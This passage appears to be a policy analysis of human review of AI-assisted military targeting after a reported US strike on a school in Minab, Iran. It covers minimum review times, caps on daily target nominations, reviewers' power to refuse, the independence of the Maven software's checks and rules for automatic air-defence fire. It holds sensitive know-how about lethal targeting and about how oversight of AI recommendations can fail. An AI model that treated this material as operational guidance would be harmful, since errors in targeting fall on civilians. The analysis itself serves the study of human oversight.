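A minimum review time gives reviewers time to check a strike but does not make them check it. An officer can answer emails until a ten-minute timer runs out. The laboratory results on time pressure are mixed, and none of the experiments tested a minimum time for approving strikes. The results in *Counting the Bandages* depended on whether the reviewer opened the right evidence, so a better rule might keep the approval button locked until the officer has opened a recent picture of the site. Officers could still open the picture without looking at it, so the exercises would have to test whether the rule raised the catch rate.

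A cap on nominations limits how many targets share the available staff time. Harper quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. That averages 342 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 57 person-hours, or about seven people working eight-hour shifts, not counting time spent on rejected nominations. A cap of 500 a day would have slowed the opening of the war, when forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, but would not have affected an average day.

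How much a delay hurts militarily depends on which targets have to wait. Surprise matters most on the first day, and once the bombing starts an enemy can move missiles and commanders, but not buildings. O'Connor, citing Axios, reports that by July the head of US Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, so postponing strikes on some fixed sites by a few days would probably not have changed much.

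A cap could also fall automatically after a disaster. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus asks why the military has no clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. For example, a force could halve its daily cap after a confirmed strike on a school until investigators found the cause. The force would have to confirm the facts itself, or an enemy could slow the campaign by inventing atrocities.

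### The power to say no

Every remedy so far helps a reviewer recognise a wrong nomination, which is useless if she cannot stop the strike. Real authority means that her refusal halts the mission unless a named superior overrules it in writing, and that refusing does not count against her in her next assessment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a documented reason for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing. When only refusals need a written reason, approving is less work. However, staff can still paste the same sentence into every approval, or have a language model write the reason.

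Nobody seems to have measured how any of this affects target review. The organisers of an exercise could do so by planting a wrong nomination, having a commander press for approval, and recording whether the reviewer objected, whether the objection stopped the strike and how long that took. The drawback is that reviewers will also refuse some sound nominations, but the organisers could count those in the same exercise.

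Review authority also requires staff to exercise it. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials have refilled a few of the posts they had cut from Central Command's civilian-harm team.

### Several options

Software that recommends a single strike encourages the officer to approve it. If it presents several options, she has to compare them, which may lead her to look at the evidence. Earlier research on automation found more bias when a machine recommended a specific action than when it only supported analysis. This finding favours presenting several options, but it comes mainly from aviation and laboratory studies.

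The options have to let the officer decide whether to strike the target. A list of three bombs for the same farmhouse only offers a choice of bomb. At least one option should be to wait for a new picture or to leave the house alone, and the list should state what would have to be true for each option to be right. War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. A longer list also takes longer to read, and reviewers who have only 20 seconds will probably take the first option, as if the software had recommended only one.

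### What Central Command changed after Minab

US Central Command has adopted several of these ideas since the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Palantir, the command and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have altered the software in dozens of ways. The changes in the table come from that article, and the other two columns are inferences from how each change would work.

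| Reported change | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies | Two connected records disagree about a building | Every connected record repeats the same mistake |
| Maven helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use | Recent pictures show a playground | A clinic looks like an office from above |
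| Analysts get more open-source intelligence | A school has a website | A new shelter has left no public trace |
| Staff follow stricter procedures to review and refresh planned targets | The site has changed since the last review | The site changes after the refresh |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says that the first function looks for information that could disqualify a target or that human reviewers might have missed. This is an improvement on software that only assembles the case for a strike. Keating describes the upgrade as a re-review before the system makes a recommendation, so it should help the reviewer before she forms a view.

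Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags an old entry, the entry stays wrong for everyone who consults the database unless a person changes it. Nobody changed the entry after the analyst's note about the school in 2019. Automatic flags will produce many more such notes, so somebody needs to be responsible for acting on them, with staff and a deadline.

None of these accounts gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate for the new functions. Running Maven on the Minab file again would be a weak test, because its developers now know the answer. A better test would use several hundred other sites with known histories, only some of which changed from military to civilian use. The Pentagon could run this test without publishing any Iranian targets.

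### Whether a second machine check is independent

A second check by software is independent only to the extent that it uses different information and fails for different reasons. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, but a hundred of them could repeat one database entry. A program that compares the entry with last week's satellite picture adds new information. But if it uses the same kind of image recogniser that nominated the target, it may misread the same roof in the same way.

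People can also come to over-trust the check itself. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence before it had any function for doing so. Now that it has one, their expectation is more reasonable, and they have even less reason to look for themselves. Suppose careful reviewers working alone would catch 60 of 100 wrong nominations and miss 40.

| Share the new check catches | Errors left if reviewers still catch 60% of the rest | Errors left if reviewers stop checking |
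|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 70 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 8 | 20 |

If the check catches 30 or 50 per cent of errors and reviewers relax completely, the force ends up worse off than before. At 80 per cent, it is better off whether or not they relax. Central Command therefore needs to know what share of errors its new check catches and how its reviewers behave when the check finds nothing. An exercise can measure both by planting errors that the software is known to miss.

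The display could also help by showing the reviewer what the software did and what information is missing, with a line such as "compared with a picture from 3 February; no ground report since 2018". A green tick suggests that somebody has verified the target. A headquarters could also pick some unflagged targets at random for a full human check, so that the absence of a flag never guarantees an easy approval.

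### When limits should replace approval

Soldiers may object that these checks will get people on their own side killed, because the enemy can strike before a review is finished. In air defence they are often right. The time available for checking is the time until the attacker arrives, minus the time the interceptor needs to reach it. The figures below are invented but plausible, and are for a crew that needs 60 seconds to check one object.

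| | Ballistic missile | Slow attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 60 km | 15 km |
| Speed | 1,500 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Time until it arrives | 40 s | 300 s |
| Time left after allowing 20 s for the interceptor | 20 s | 280 s |

The crew cannot properly check the missile. They can check one drone easily and four in succession, but not 50 that arrive together. If missiles and large swarms required individual approval, the crew would have to either approve each shot without properly checking the target or take a hit.

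Deaths in an attack are evidence for faster approval only if waiting for approval delayed the defence. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that, according to the Army's review, radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded. Nobody was waiting for permission to fire, so these soldiers needed better detection or a better shelter.

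Limits set in advance should replace approval of each strike only where those limits can keep civilians out of danger and a reviewer would have no time to check or no information that the weapon lacks. For example, an order might allow automatic fire for 12 hours at objects that are above a certain speed, descending towards the base and outside the corridors for friendly aircraft. A strike on a fixed building does not qualify, however urgent the campaign, because a few minutes' delay rarely endangers anyone. A rocket launcher about to fire is a harder case. If a crew can still see it, a short review focused on who is nearby is probably better than a full review or none.

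Before exempting any category from review, a force should have evidence that the weapon makes very few mistakes in it. *Counting the Bandages* recommends using the rule of three to decide how much evidence is enough. By that rule, a force that would accept one mistaken engagement in 1,000 needs about 3,000 engagements without a mistake, most of which would have to be simulated. The AI in that paper made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

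Someone must also be accountable for the limits. Nobody was held accountable for the rules that the Patriot crew followed when it shot down the British Tornado. An order for automatic fire should therefore name the commander who approved the limits and the official who vouched for the tests. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the legal duty to verify targets already includes ensuring that an AI decision-support system is accurate and reliable. For defence systems, the order should also expire on a fixed date and state when the commander must withdraw it sooner, for instance if friendly flights greatly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did in 2003. If a weapon operating within its limits hits an airliner, investigators can start with the person who set those limits. If automatic fire continued after conditions had changed, they can start with the person who left it on.
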